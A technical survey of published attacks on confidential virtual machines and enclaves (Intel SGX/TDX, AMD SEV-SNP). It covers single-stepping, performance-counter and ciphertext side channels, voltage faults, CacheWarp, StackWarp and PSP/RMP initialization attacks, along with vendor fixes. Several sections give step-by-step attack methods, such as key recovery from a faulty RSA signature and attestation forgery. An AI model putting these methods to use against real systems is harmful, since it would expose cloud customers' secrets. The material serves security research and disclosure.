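The new version stopped all known single-stepping attacks on TDX until August 2025, when Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues made single-stepping possible again in *TDXploit*. They ran their own CVM on the same machine to recover the countermeasure's internal state, which let them predict and even steer what it would do to the victim. Their single-stepping was more than 99.99% accurate, better than on a system with no countermeasure, and they demonstrated it on ECDSA in OpenSSL. Each step took 3.7 milliseconds, or 37 seconds for 10,000 instructions, so an attacker still needs page faults to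 find the short stretch of code worth stepping through.

Rauscher and colleagues also found that an instruction that flushes one cache line works on a TDX guest's memory, and that its timing shows whether the guest has recently used that line. Using this timing alone, they recovered an AES key from an implementation that uses lookup tables after 8,986 encryptions. By combining it with stepping, they recovered the secret used to generate one-time login codes from a single run.

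### Performance counters

Processors count events such as cache misses, completed instructions and branches taken, mainly to help engineers find out why a program is slow. SGX stops these counters while an enclave runs, but SEV-SNP leaves them on. Gast and colleagues tested 335 kinds of event on an AMD server and found that a hypervisor could observe 228 of them while a CVM was running.

They combined the counters with single-stepping. After each step, the hypervisor checks how many branches the guest has completed and how many it has taken. If only the first number has risen, the guest has reached a conditional branch and not taken it. RSA signing code in the Mbed TLS library branched on successive bits of the private key, so the record of which branches were taken revealed the key. The team recovered all ten of its 4,096-bit test keys, each from one signature and in less than eight minutes.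 They had set the library to process one key bit at a time, which simplifies the attack, though earlier work indicates that the attack extends to other settings.

Counters can also reveal differences between instructions that are too small to time. Other researchers had tried to exploit slight variations in how long divisions take on AMD's Zen 3 chips, but could not measure them. A counter gives the hypervisor the number of cycles directly, and Gast and colleagues used one to attack an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

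TU Graz, the team's university, notes that cloud providers could switch the counters off but rely on them to monitor their systems, and that security tools use them to detect malware. AMD had excluded such leaks from SEV-SNP's aims, reasoning that customers need to protect their data but that the code processing it is usually not secret. The RSA attack shows that public code can leak secret data when the path taken through the code depends on that data.

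Some customers also want to hide the code itself. In *Lost in the Pages*, Berthilsson and Gehrmann (2025) attacked programs in WebAssembly, a compact code format used in web browsers and on servers. An interpreter inside the CVM reads each instruction, finds the matching routine in a table and jumps to it. A simple addition becomes eight native instructions, which gives a single-stepping attacker more to observe, and the attacker has only 172 core WebAssembly instructions to distinguish.

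After each step, the researchers' hypervisor removed access to all of the guest's pages. The faults raised by the next instruction showed every page it touched and whether it read, wrote or executed there. Reads followed immediately by a jump revealed the page holding the interpreter's table, and similar patterns revealed the interpreter's working memory. They compared the trace with fingerprints recorded from known code on an identical machine. In most cases they recovered more than 70% of the program, whereas an earlier attack on SGX that did not use these address patterns had recovered 50% at best. They assumed a standard interpreter that the attacker could identify. Programs compiled to native code are harder to recover.

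### Constant-time code

Cryptographers have a general defence against attacks on data. In constant-time code, neither the sequence of instructions nor the addresses the program uses may depend on a secret. Suppose a program must choose x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0. Ordinary code would branch. Constant-time code first turns the bit into a mask m, which is all ones or all zeros, and then computes

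result = (x AND m) OR (y AND NOT m)

The processor runs the same instructions and reads both x and y in either case, so page faults, instruction counts and branch counters look the same too.

Programmers find this hard to get right, as the flaws in OpenSSL and wolfSSL show. It is feasible for a cryptographic library, but Wilke argues that nobody can rewrite all the software in a virtual machine this way. A CVM with a complete operating system therefore contains a lot of code that leaks.

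### Watching the ciphertext

Constant-time code hides which instructions run and which addresses they use, but the values it writes still depend on the secret. On SEV-SNP, the hypervisor can read the ciphertext of those values and, because the encryption is deterministic, tell when a value recurs. In the example above, m has only two possible values. If the program stores m repeatedly in one place, and nothing else in that 16-byte block changes, the hypervisor sees two ciphertexts that follow the pattern of the secret bits. It does not know which ciphertext stands for 1, but it can try both possibilities.

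Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIPHERLEAKS*, were the first to exploit this on AMD's processors. The processor saves a stopped CVM's encrypted registers at the same address every time. A hypervisor that repeatedly interrupts the guest can see when a register value recurs and build a dictionary linking ciphertexts to known values. They used this to steal keys from OpenSSL's constant-time implementations of RSA and ECDSA. AMD responded by having the processor mix a fresh random value into the registers each time it saves them.

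That protection covered only the saved registers. Li, Wilke and colleagues showed in *A Systematic Look at Ciphertext Side Channels on AMD SEV-SNP* that any page of memory can leak in the same way, including program stacks and the operating system's data. Other researchers have used the channel to infer the weights and inputs of neural networks. In *CipherH*, Deng, Li and colleagues used an automated search to find more than 200 vulnerable points in the RSA and elliptic-curve code of three major libraries.

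Programs can combine each sensitive value with a fresh random number before writing it to memory, so that repeated values no longer produce the same ciphertext. Wichelmann, Pätschke and colleagues (2022) developed a tool that adds this masking to existing programs, and *CipherGuard* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proposed a compiler-based defence. These defences slow programs down and protect only the code to which developers have applied them.

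### Moving pages to test guesses

CipherLeaks and the attacks that followed it mostly needed a value to repeat at one address. The address-dependent tweak prevented a hypervisor from comparing ciphertexts at different addresses. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025), in *Heracles*, got around this with a command that hypervisors use to tidy up memory. The hypervisor can ask the PSP to move a guest's page to another physical address, and the PSP re-encrypts the page for its new location. The guest cannot detect the move. This lets a hypervisor test guesses about secret data:

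1. It records the ciphertext of the page that holds the secret and has the PSP move that page elsewhere.
2. It sends the guest a network packet, which the guest's operating system copies into its own encrypted memory. The packet contains a guess at the secret.
3. It has the PSP move the page with the guess to the address where the secret used to be. If the new ciphertext matches the recorded one, the guess is correct.

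Cryptographers call this a chosen-plaintext oracle because the attacker can obtain the ciphertext of any data it chooses. Guessing a 16-byte block of random data would still take about 2¹²⁷ attempts on average, which is infeasible. Heracles succeeds by attacking data while it changes one byte at a time. If the attacker already knows the other fifteen bytes, it needs at most 256 guesses to find the changed byte, so the whole block takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses.

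Programs handle many secrets this way. The Linux tool sudo, for example, stores a password one character at a time in a buffer of zeros. Large copies hindered the attack because the processor moved 96 bytes in one uninterruptible step. Marking the memory as uncacheable in the hypervisor's page tables made the processor copy single bytes again, so the hypervisor could use SEV-Step to stop the guest after each byte.

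Heracles took 1.3 seconds on average to recover a random byte, and the researchers estimate that a 16-character password would take about 6.5 seconds. They also recovered a secret exponent from Mbed TLS and hijacked a web session. Heracles can also read data in the operating system's kernel, which existing masking tools do not protect, so keys and files there remain exposed even if every application uses masking.

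Yan, Huang and colleagues used the same command in *Relocate-Vote* without planting guesses. Their hypervisor moves many of the guest's pages through one physical location and counts the ciphertexts that appear there. Because so much of memory is empty, the most common ciphertext at each position usually encrypts zeros. The hypervisor can then map the zero and non-zero blocks of any page it moves there. The map of a page table, for instance, reveals the addresses of a program's libraries, which defeats a standard defence that randomises them. The team also reconstructed three-dimensional objects from a library used in medical imaging and industrial design, and obtained information about the text given to a language model.

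AMD learned of both attacks in January 2025. In May it published a firmware specification that allows restrictions on moving pages, but it described the specification as a feature update, not a response to Heracles. The restriction works on existing chips but makes it harder for cloud providers to move idle memory to disk or combine scattered free pages.

### What ciphertext hiding closes

With ciphertext hiding, Zen 5 chips check the hypervisor's reads of guest memory as well as its writes. Schlüter and colleagues conclude that this fully stops Heracles and software-based ciphertext attacks in general. Ciphertext hiding would also stop Relocate-Vote, which depends on reading ciphertext too.

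According to Yan and colleagues, the cloud provider and the customer must both request the protection, which also needs memory modules with an optional feature. When they wrote in 2025, hypervisors at Amazon, Microsoft and Google could still read the ciphertext of SEV-SNP guests. Schlüter and colleagues could not turn on the protection, even with a Zen 5 chip that reported support for it, so they could not measure how much it slows a server.

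Ciphertext hiding does not stop attacks that use page faults, single-stepping or cache timing. AMD's *SNPeek* (2026), a February security bulletin responding to a new toolkit for such attacks, classes all of the toolkit's techniques as known and outside SEV-SNP's threat model. It points to PMC virtualization, a separate Zen 5 feature, for performance counters and recommends constant-time code for the rest. Ciphertext hiding also leaves the encryption itself unchanged, so ciphertext in the memory modules still repeats, and anyone who can attach an interposer can record it.

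## Making a protected program compute wrongly

A host that cannot read a protected program's memory may still be able to make the program compute wrongly. In a fault attack, the attacker causes an error at a chosen moment and exploits what the program does with the wrong result. An error in a password check can let a stranger log in, and an error in a digital signature can reveal the key that made it. Researchers first studied such attacks mainly on smartcards and other small devices that an attacker could hold and tamper with. On a server, system software controls the voltage, caches and interrupts, so it can sometimes cause the error without physical access to the machine.

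### How a wrong signature gives away its key

RSA, a widely used signature scheme, uses a public number N that is the product of two secret primes, p and q. To sign a message m, the owner computes s = mᵈ mod N with a private exponent d. Anyone can verify the signature by checking that sᵉ mod N equals m, where e is the public exponent.

The numbers are thousands of bits long, so many libraries take a shortcut. They compute the signature once modulo p and once modulo q, then combine the halves with a rule called the Chinese remainder theorem. This is about four times faster, but it is dangerous if one half goes wrong. A small example with N = 143 = 11 × 13, e = 7, d = 103 and m = 5 shows why:

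1. The signer computes 5¹⁰³ mod 11 = 4 and 5¹⁰³ mod 13 = 8. The only number below 143 that leaves remainder 4 on division by 11 and 8 on division by 13 is 125, which is the correct signature.
2. Suppose a fault turns the 8 into a 9. The signer combines 4 and 9 and publishes 48.
3. The attacker knows N, e and m, and computes 48⁷ mod 143 = 126. A correct signature would have given 5.
4. The half modulo 11 was right, so 126 and 5 still agree modulo 11, and their difference, 121, is a multiple of 11. The half modulo 13 was wrong, so 121 is not a multiple of 13.
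5. The greatest common divisor of 121 and 143 is therefore 11. Dividing 143 by 11 gives 13, and with both primes the attacker can compute d.

A computer finds a greatest common divisor almost instantly even for numbers as large as those used in practice, whereas factoring N directly is infeasible. Any error works if it affects only one of the two halves. An attacker who does not know m can instead use the difference between the faulty signature and a correct signature on the same message. Here that difference is 125 − 48 = 77, which also shares the factor 11 with 143.

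### Plundervolt

Processors need more voltage at higher clock speeds. To save power, they run at little more than the voltage each speed requires. Intel's Core processors had an undocumented interface through which privileged software could lower the voltage further. If the voltage is slightly too low, the slowest circuits may not finish in time, and the processor continues with a wrong result.

Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, in *Plundervolt*, turned this interface against SGX. They told Intel in June 2019 and published that December. The attack assumes a hostile operating system, as SGX's threat model does:

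1. The attacker fixes the clock speed and lowers the voltage in tiny steps until a test program starts to get multiplications wrong. The margin is narrow. On one processor, only about 30 millivolts separated the first errors from a crash.
2. The attacker lowers the voltage by that amount just before the enclave starts a cryptographic operation.
3. A multiplication or an encryption step inside the enclave returns a wrong result. Client SGX's tree of checksums does not detect it, because the error happens inside the processor, before the result goes to memory. The tree then faithfully protects the wrong value.
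4. The attacker restores the voltage, collects the enclave's output and computes the key from it.

Multiplications failed in the tests, probably because they pass through longer chains of circuits. The processor's built-in instruction for a round of AES encryption also failed, but additions and bitwise operations never did.

The team's first attempt on RSA, using Intel's cryptographic library, produced useless signatures, presumably because both halves of the computation were wrong. They then restored the voltage a third of the way through the operation, so that only one half was wrong. A single faulty signature was then enough to recover the full 2,048-bit key.

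AES with a 128-bit key encrypts each block in ten rounds. The faults flipped a single bit in one round, and the attacker needs a flip in the eighth round, which took about five tries on average. The attacker then compares the faulty ciphertext with the correct one for the same input. The flipped bit spreads through the remaining rounds in a pattern that depends on the key, so comparing them rules out almost every candidate key. Finding the key took about 2³² trial encryptions, and the whole attack took a couple of minutes.

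Attackers can also target code that isn't cryptographic. Programs multiply to work out where an item in a long list lies in memory. Murdock and colleagues built an enclave that checked software authors against a list of approved ones, then made that multiplication give a wrong result. Although its code had no bug, the enclave looked for the entry outside its protected memory, where the attacker had placed a forged one. A cryptographic library can defend itself by checking each signature before releasing it, but it is hard to check every multiplication in a program this way. The standard runtime code of even a minimal enclave contained 23 such multiplications with Intel's development kit and 203 with Microsoft's.

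All nine SGX processors that the team tested were vulnerable. They were desktop and laptop chips of six models, from the Skylake generation to Coffee Lake Refresh. The team also tested one Xeon server processor, but it lacked SGX and its voltage did not respond to the interface, so the experiments did not show that the attack worked on servers. *V0LTpwn* (2019), by a separate team, described a similar attack that made computations fail in SGX enclaves on several generations of Intel chips.

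Intel disabled the interface that let software change the voltage. Restoring the normal voltage whenever an enclave started would not have been enough, because all cores share one supply and software on another core could lower it again while the enclave was running. A list of safe voltages would also have been hard to draw up, because the point of failure varied with temperature and even between two chips of the same model. The Hacker News (2019) reported the release of microcode and BIOS updates when the attack became public. The microcode makes attestation show whether the interface is off, and the processor derives different sealing and attestation keys depending on the setting. A customer can thus refuse a machine whose owner has left the interface on. On two computers that another team tested in 2020, the newest BIOS still allowed software to lower the voltage.

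### Voltage attacks that survive the fix

On these Intel machines, a separate regulator chip on the motherboard supplies the processor's voltage. The processor sends it requests over a serial link. Murdock and colleagues had warned that these requests appeared to be unauthenticated, so someone with access to the board could forge them.

*VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2020) confirmed this. The team attached a circuit board costing about $30 to the link and sent their own requests to the regulator. Because the attack does not use the software interface, Intel's fix has no effect on it. The team repeated Plundervolt's attacks and recovered keys from enclaves that used the Mbed TLS library and from an unmodified file-encryption sample by Microsoft. They also caused errors that nobody had seen with software alone, such as brief delays in writing to memory.

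Intel replied that "opening the case and tampering of internal hardware" fell outside SGX's threat model, and did not address the attack further. Chen and colleagues objected that much published research assumed SGX could protect a program from a cloud provider with physical access. Companies had encouraged the same belief. Microsoft advertised protection from insiders, and the software firm Fortanix told customers they need not trust the infrastructure provider. VoltPillager's tests covered small desktop systems. *PMFault* (2023) extended the work to server processors, attacking them through their boards' management interfaces.

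In 2021, Buhren and colleagues attacked AMD's PSP with a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance of the power supply. The PSP is a more valuable target than any single CVM. According to *PMFault*, the attack requires access to the motherboard and lets the attacker load custom firmware onto the PSP, then extract both the memory encryption keys and the secrets behind its attestation. After that, the attacker no longer needs access to the machine. Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues point out in *CacheWarp* that the stolen secrets are enough to fake attestation reports.

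### CacheWarp

In November 2023, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA research centre in Germany, disclosed a software-only attack that lets a hypervisor break SEV-SNP's guarantee of memory integrity.

When a program writes to memory, the new value first goes into the processor's cache, and the processor copies it to the memory modules later. An instruction called INVD empties the cache without copying anything. It has very few legitimate uses. In CacheWarp, the hypervisor interrupts a CVM, has the processor save the changes that the guest should keep, and uses INVD to throw away the rest. When the guest resumes, it reads the old value from memory. Neither the encryption nor the RMP detects this, because the old ciphertext is genuine and the hypervisor never wrote to the guest's page. (An attacker with an interposer can get a similar effect by dropping writes on the memory bus.)

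The attacker cannot choose the value the guest reads, but an old value is often enough. The Linux tool sudo, which runs commands with administrator rights, stores the user's identity number in memory that it has first filled with zeros, and zero is the administrator's number. If the hypervisor drops the write that stores the user's number, sudo treats an ordinary user as the administrator and does not ask for a password. The exploit worked in 99 of 100 attempts.

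The researchers also logged into an OpenSSH server, a standard tool for remote access, without a valid password. When a program calls a function, it saves to memory the address the function should return to. If the hypervisor drops that write, the function returns to an older address left in the same memory location. This made the OpenSSH server treat the scrambled form of the attacker's password as the stored one. The server then compared it with itself and accepted the login in all ten attempts.

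The team ran these two exploits on SEV-ES, the predecessor of SEV-SNP, because the guest's progress is easier to follow there. AMD never designed SEV-ES to protect memory integrity, so the exploits are weaker evidence about SEV-SNP than their success rates suggest. The third exploit ran on an up-to-date SEV-SNP server. The researchers dropped writes at random moments while the guest was signing with RSA. Out of 100 attempts, 28 produced a faulty signature that revealed the private key, one crashed the system and the rest had no effect. Each attempt took less than two seconds. The other two exploits should also work on SEV-SNP, since the flaw is the same and hypervisors can single-step SEV-SNP guests too.

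AMD lists its first three generations of EPYC server processors as affected. It issued microcode and firmware updates for the third, Zen 3, and expected them not to reduce performance. It also published the version numbers that customers should look for in an attestation report. AMD issued no fix for the first two generations because they do not offer SEV-SNP. Zen 4 was not affected. Intel processors were not affected either, because they block INVD when SGX is active, and TDX depends on SGX.

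### StackWarp

Many of the same researchers broke SEV-SNP's integrity again with *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues), made public on 15 January 2026. The attack targets the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps return addresses and temporary data. A register called the stack pointer marks the current position in the stack. Programs change this position constantly, so modern processors have a "stack engine" that keeps a running total of the changes instead of updating the register each time.

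AMD's processors have an undocumented setting that turns off the stack engine. The two threads on a core share this setting, and the processor does not properly coordinate a change made by one thread with the work of the other. If the engine turns off during stack operations, the processor withholds the pending change to the stack pointer until the engine is turned back on, then applies the whole amount. A hypervisor can build up a change of a chosen size, run a CVM on one thread and release the change from the other. The guest's stack pointer then moves by up to 640 bytes in either direction, and the guest reads the wrong return addresses or data.

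The researchers found the flaw by systematically flipping settings on one thread and watching for wrong results in a guest on the other. They then built four exploits:

| Target | What the shifted stack pointer does | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| RSA signing | Spoils half of a signature, which reveals the key | 49 of 100 |
| OpenSSH login | Skips the password comparison and returns a value that means "accepted" | 7 of 10 |
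| sudo | Replaces the user's identity number with zero | 16 of 20 |
| Linux kernel | Makes the kernel jump to addresses that the attacker supplied | 10 of 10 |

The OpenSSH and sudo exploits ran on a Zen 4 server and took less than eight seconds per attempt. Failed attempts did not crash the guest, so an attacker could try again. The researchers obtained the perfect score against the kernel on a laptop processor that they list as unable to run SEV guests, so that result demonstrates the method but not an attack on a working CVM.

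Accounts of which chips are affected also differ. CISPA's press statement *StackWarp* (2026) names every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists servers from Zen 3 onward and marks the first two EPYC generations as not affected. The lists probably differ because the researchers found the faulty coordination in all five generations, while AMD counts only chips that offer SEV-SNP. The researchers tested Zen 5 on a desktop processor without SEV, but AMD's list shows that Zen 5 servers needed the fix.

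AMD rated the flaw as low severity under one version of the standard scoring system and medium under the next. Both scores assume no loss of confidentiality, even though the RSA exploit extracted a private key from a CVM. An attacker who can change what a program does can also breach confidentiality by making the program reveal its secrets.

The researchers reported the flaw in March 2025, and AMD released microcode for the affected servers that July, six months before publication. Some server makers received the full firmware package only in December. Customers can check the microcode version through attestation on most of the affected models. On an unpatched machine, turning off thread sharing also blocks the attack. AMD has designed an option that keeps the second thread idle while a CVM runs and records this in the attestation report, but the standard Linux hypervisor did not yet support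 it when the paper was written.

Software defences inside the guest give only partial protection. Constant-time code does not help, because the attacker is changing the computation rather than observing it. AMD's shadow stack, a hardware-checked second copy of the return addresses, would stop the kernel exploit but not the one against sudo, which alters data rather than return addresses. The team also ran its search on an Intel server with TDX and found no comparable effect.

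### Heckler and WeSee

A hypervisor can sometimes corrupt a guest without a hardware fault. The guest depends on the hypervisor to deliver interrupts, such as the signal that a network packet has arrived, and its operating system runs a routine called a handler for each one. Some handlers change the state of the interrupted program. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that a hypervisor could inject interrupts that should never come from outside the guest, and that Linux would act on them.

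*Heckler* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) exploits an old mechanism for requesting services from the Linux kernel. A program triggers a particular interrupt, and the kernel returns the result in a register. If the hypervisor injects that interrupt, the kernel responds as if the program had made a request and overwrites the register. The hypervisor can time this to happen just after a password check stores its result there, so that the program treats the kernel's value as the result of the check. The attack bypassed authentication in OpenSSH and sudo on both SEV-SNP and TDX.

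*WeSee* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) exploits an exception that AMD created specifically for CVMs. The processor raises this exception when a guest needs the hypervisor's help, for example to communicate with a device. The guest's handler then copies the necessary values into memory that the hypervisor can read, and copies the result back into the guest after the hypervisor answers. In the attack, the hypervisor injects the exception itself and gives a false reason for it. The handler cannot detect that the guest made no request. Depending on the stated reason, it copies the guest's register values out to the hypervisor or writes the hypervisor's values into the guest. By repeating this, the team stole the keys that protected a web server's connections, changed firewall rules and opened a command line with administrator rights. The attack applies only to SEV-SNP, because TDX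 does not use this exception.

Neither attack depends on a defect in a particular generation of chips. According to SC Media's *Novel Ahoi attacks could compromise confidential VMs*, AMD traced Heckler to the way Linux supported SEV-SNP. Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's EC2 were unaffected, though Amazon planned fixes for its own version of Linux. The Heckler team also wrote stopgap kernel patches for TDX, and by the time of StackWarp, Zhang and colleagues described both attacks as mitigated. Customers can install a patched kernel without relying on the host, and can use the launch measurement to confirm that the patched kernel started. CacheWarp and StackWarp required new microcode, which only the host can load.

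## Corrupting AMD's protections while the server starts

CacheWarp and StackWarp corrupted a CVM's computation but left the Reverse Map Table (RMP) intact. Since October 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich have published five attacks on the RMP or the Platform Security Processor (PSP) that maintains it. All five let a malicious host read and write a running CVM's memory.

### Why start-up is fragile

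When an AMD server starts, the PSP runs first. It sets up the memory controllers and the routes to main memory, then starts one of the main cores, which runs the motherboard maker's BIOS. The BIOS sets up the other cores and the attached devices, signals to the PSP that it has finished, and hands control to the host's operating system. When the hypervisor later requests SEV-SNP, the PSP writes the first version of the RMP.

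The RMP needs 16 bytes per page, or about 4 gigabytes on a server with a terabyte of memory. That is far too much to keep on the chip, so the table is stored in ordinary main memory. Once the table is in force, its entries for the pages that hold it prevent the hypervisor from writing to those pages. Until the PSP has written those entries, another mechanism has to block such writes.

The PSP's writes must also cross an interconnect that the BIOS helps configure. AMD builds its server processors from several small dies, called chiplets, and joins them with this interconnect, Infinity Fabric. Its two parts are the Data Fabric, which carries reads and writes between cores, memory and devices, and the Control Fabric, which carries settings to the chip's components, including the encryption keys that the PSP loads into the memory controllers.

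Some physical addresses on the Data Fabric lead to devices, such as network cards and graphics cards, instead of memory. Software controls these devices with ordinary reads and writes to their addresses, which is called memory-mapped I/O. The fabric therefore keeps one set of routing rules for memory and another for devices. The PSP sets the memory rules, and the BIOS cannot change them. The BIOS sets the device rules, because the board's maker knows which devices are attached and how much address space each one needs.

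AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as hostile, so the PSP checks the configuration before it enables SEV-SNP. XCA, the ETH Zurich team's website on what it calls interconnect corruption attacks, attributes the problem to AMD's design of the fabric for conventional servers, whose owners trust the BIOS and the hypervisor. In confidential computing, neither is trusted, but both can still reconfigure the fabric.

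### RMPocalypse

The earliest of the five attacks did not involve routing. While the PSP writes the RMP, a temporary barrier at the memory controllers blocks the main cores from that region of memory. *RMPocalypse* (2025) got past the barrier by using the cache:

1. During initialization, the hypervisor writes to an address inside the RMP. The new value stays in a core's cache, where the barrier has no effect.
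2. The PSP writes the correct table to memory and reports that it has finished. The barrier comes down, and from then on the cores check their writes against the RMP.
3. The hypervisor flushes its cache. The RMP check applies when a core writes to the cache, not when the cache later writes to memory, so the hypervisor's old value goes through and replaces the PSP's.

A single 8-byte write is enough if it hits an entry that protects the table itself, because the hypervisor can then change all the other entries. The attack worked every time on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, the three generations that support SEV-SNP. According to The Hacker News (2025), AMD assigned the flaw CVE-2025-0033, described it as a race condition and rated its severity 5.9 out of 10.

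### Fabricked

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde attacked the route between the PSP and memory. They reported the attack to AMD in August 2025, and AMD published its advisory in April 2026.

Normally the BIOS signals the PSP to lock the routing rules before the operating system starts. The researchers modified their server's BIOS to leave the rules unlocked. The server still started with SEV-SNP enabled.

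At first this did not help them, because SEV-SNP does not rely on devices for anything important. They tried mapping a device range over an address in main memory, but a core that read the address still got the value they had stored in memory. This is because each request from a core specifies whether it is for memory or for a device, and the fabric applies the matching rules.

A network card gave a different result. Before a device may write to memory, the IOMMU looks up the page in the RMP. When the researchers set a device range to cover the RMP, these lookups failed because the fabric sent them there instead of to memory. For requests from the input/output side of the chip, the fabric applies the device rules first and uses the memory rules only if no device rule matches. The PSP is also attached on that side, and the researchers confirmed in a test that the fabric treats its requests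 the same way.

The full attack has four steps:

1. The modified BIOS leaves the device rules unlocked.
2. The hypervisor fills the RMP's future location with contents of its choice. It then lays a device range over that location, with no device behind it, and asks the PSP to enable SEV-SNP.
3. The PSP writes the table. The fabric routes the writes to the empty range and discards them. The PSP receives no error and reports success.
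4. The hypervisor restores the original routing. The cores now enforce an RMP that the PSP never initialized, and the hypervisor can write to it.

With that access, the hypervisor attacks the guest context page, where the PSP stores a CVM's launch measurement and a setting that permits debugging. The PSP encrypts this page but does not check its integrity, so only the RMP prevents the hypervisor from overwriting it.

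In debug mode, the PSP decrypts a CVM's memory for the hypervisor on request. The attestation report shows whether debugging is allowed, so the hypervisor waits until the customer has checked the report before it changes the setting. It cannot choose the new plaintext without the key, but it can replace the 16-byte block that contains the setting with arbitrary ciphertext, which decrypts to effectively random data. The debug bit is then on half the time, and if it is off, the hypervisor tries another value. Over 1,006 runs, the attack needed 1.97 tries on average and took 1.59 milliseconds. The CVM cannot detect the failed tries.

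To forge an attestation, the hypervisor launches the software the customer expects and records the stored measurement. It then launches a malicious version and copies the recorded measurement into that version's guest context page just before the guest requests its report. The PSP signs a report that describes the harmless software. The attack worked every time. The signature is genuine, so checking the certificates does not expose the fraud.

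Two faults made the attack possible. First, the PSP's firmware did not verify that the BIOS had locked the rules. The firmware mapped memory and device addresses and confirmed that the RMP was in memory, but the hypervisor could change the routes afterwards. Second, the fabric applied device rules even to requests that the PSP's code marks as meant for memory. The researchers could not tell whether this was a hardware bug or intended behavior, because AMD does not publish that part of the design. They recommended that the PSP check the lock or set it itself, then rebuild its map, because a malicious BIOS could create the overlap before the rules are locked.

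Schlüter and colleagues tested only one processor, the Zen 5 EPYC 9135, because they had no suitable motherboard for older chips. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-54510 and describes it as affecting "some Zen 5-based products". It also lists fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers, so those may also be affected. AMD scored the flaw at 5.9, counting a loss of integrity but none of confidentiality, even though debug mode exposes all of a CVM's memory.

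### BreakFAST

Fabricked makes the PSP's writes disappear. BreakFAST, made public on 12 May 2026, delivers them to a place where they do damage.

Some of the chip's components, such as the power management unit, respond to their own address ranges. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde found in *BREAKFAST* that the hypervisor can move these ranges and read from them, but its writes either fail or have no visible effect. Requests on the fabric carry a privilege level from 0, the highest, to 7. The hypervisor's requests have level 7, microcode's level 2 and the PSP's level 0.

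The hypervisor therefore gets the PSP to write for it. It starts a CVM and moves a component's address range on top of that CVM's memory. Then it requests a routine service from the PSP, such as moving a page. The PSP writes data that the hypervisor chose to an address that should map to memory, and the fabric delivers the data to the component with the PSP's full privilege. This is a confused deputy attack, in which a privileged party misuses its authority on behalf of a less privileged one.

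The researchers aimed these writes at an undocumented component that exposes the Control Fabric's four gigabytes of settings through a movable one-megabyte window. One write moves the window, and another changes a setting inside it. They used this to turn off the IOMMU's SEV-SNP checks, which let any device under the hypervisor's control read and write CVM memory. They then enabled debugging on a victim CVM and forged its attestation. The attack took 1 to 25 milliseconds, and XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026) reports that it always succeeded on the Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors the team tested.

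AMD assigned BreakFAST two identifiers, CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972. In its May bulletin, AMD (2026) gave the second a severity score of 8.5 and warned that it could allow an attacker to run arbitrary code on the PSP. That would be worse than anything the researchers demonstrated, because all of SEV-SNP's guarantees depend on the PSP.

### Staleus

When the PSP accesses memory, the hardware normally checks the main cores' caches for a newer version of the data. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) describes a setting that lets the hypervisor turn off this check for the PSP. The PSP's reads and writes still go to the right place, but the PSP and the main cores see different contents there.

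The PSP then reads out-of-date values from memory, while the cores use the newer ones in their caches. The PSP's own writes can also be lost if a core still holds an older copy of the same data and later writes it back to memory over them. The attack used these effects to forge a guest context page and switch on debugging, again on Zen 4 and Zen 5.

XCA reports a 100% success rate, but AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, an advisory of 9 June 2026, states that the attack depends on a race condition and "precise timing". It scores the flaw, CVE-2025-54509, at only 4.0. AMD had also called RMPocalypse a race condition, and that attack worked every time too. A race condition is a serious obstacle to an attacker who has to wait for the right moment, but the hypervisor can largely create that moment because it decides when to call the PSP and when to flush the caches.

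### Mior

Mior became public in November 2026, in the same week as Skyfall. Like Fabricked, it corrupts the RMP during initialization, but it reroutes both the PSP's writes and its reads to a real device that the attacker controls, in this case a graphics card (XCA, *Mior*, 2026).

The Hacker News reports that the researchers used a graphics card because they believe the PSP reads values back to check them. An empty range would fail such a check, but a graphics card has its own memory, so it stores what the PSP writes and returns it when read. Initialization finishes without errors, while part of the real RMP, including the entry that protects the table, stays uninitialized.

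The team then turned on debugging in a CVM that had it disabled, and used the PSP's debug commands to read and write the machine's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts on an EPYC 9135. In another test, the team copied a harmless CVM's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious CVM's reports described the harmless software. The team considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but had no machine of either generation whose BIOS it could change.

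Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding switched on. The hypervisor does not need the ciphertext because the PSP decrypts the memory for it. A customer who chose Zen 5 for its protection against Heracles and similar attacks was therefore still exposed to Mior.

### What the attacker needs

| Attack | Made public | What it corrupts | Attacker controls | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | October 2025 | The RMP, through a delayed write from the cache | Hypervisor | Zen 3, 4 and 5 |
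| Fabricked | April 2026 | The RMP, because the PSP's writes vanish | BIOS and hypervisor | Zen 5 |
| BreakFAST | May 2026 | On-chip settings, through the PSP's writes | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and 5 |
| Staleus | June 2026 | The PSP's view of memory | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and 5 |
| Mior | November 2026 | The RMP, because a graphics card receives the PSP's writes | BIOS, hypervisor and a device | Zen 5 |

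None of these attacks requires physical access to the server. Fabricked and Mior need control of the BIOS as well as the hypervisor, and AMD's threat model assumes an attacker may control both. Unlike VoltPillager, these attacks therefore break a security guarantee that the vendor made.

Some motherboards only start a BIOS signed by their manufacturer. This check could stop an intruder who has taken over a hypervisor, but not a hostile cloud company, since large providers often design their own boards. SEV-SNP is not involved in the check, and AMD does not ask customers to trust the board's maker. On an unpatched server, the intruder could still use RMPocalypse, BreakFAST or Staleus, which require control of only the hypervisor.

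### AMD's fixes

AMD received the reports on Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus in August and September 2025 and fixed all three in the same firmware packages. It released the package for Zen 5 servers to manufacturers on 26 November 2025 and the one for Zen 4 on 15 December. A package for Zen 3, dated 2 December, fixes Fabricked and one of the two BreakFAST flaws. Fixes for embedded processors followed in 2026. For Mior, AMD lists new SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026. It planned to give server makers the full platform firmware in December, a month after the attack became public.

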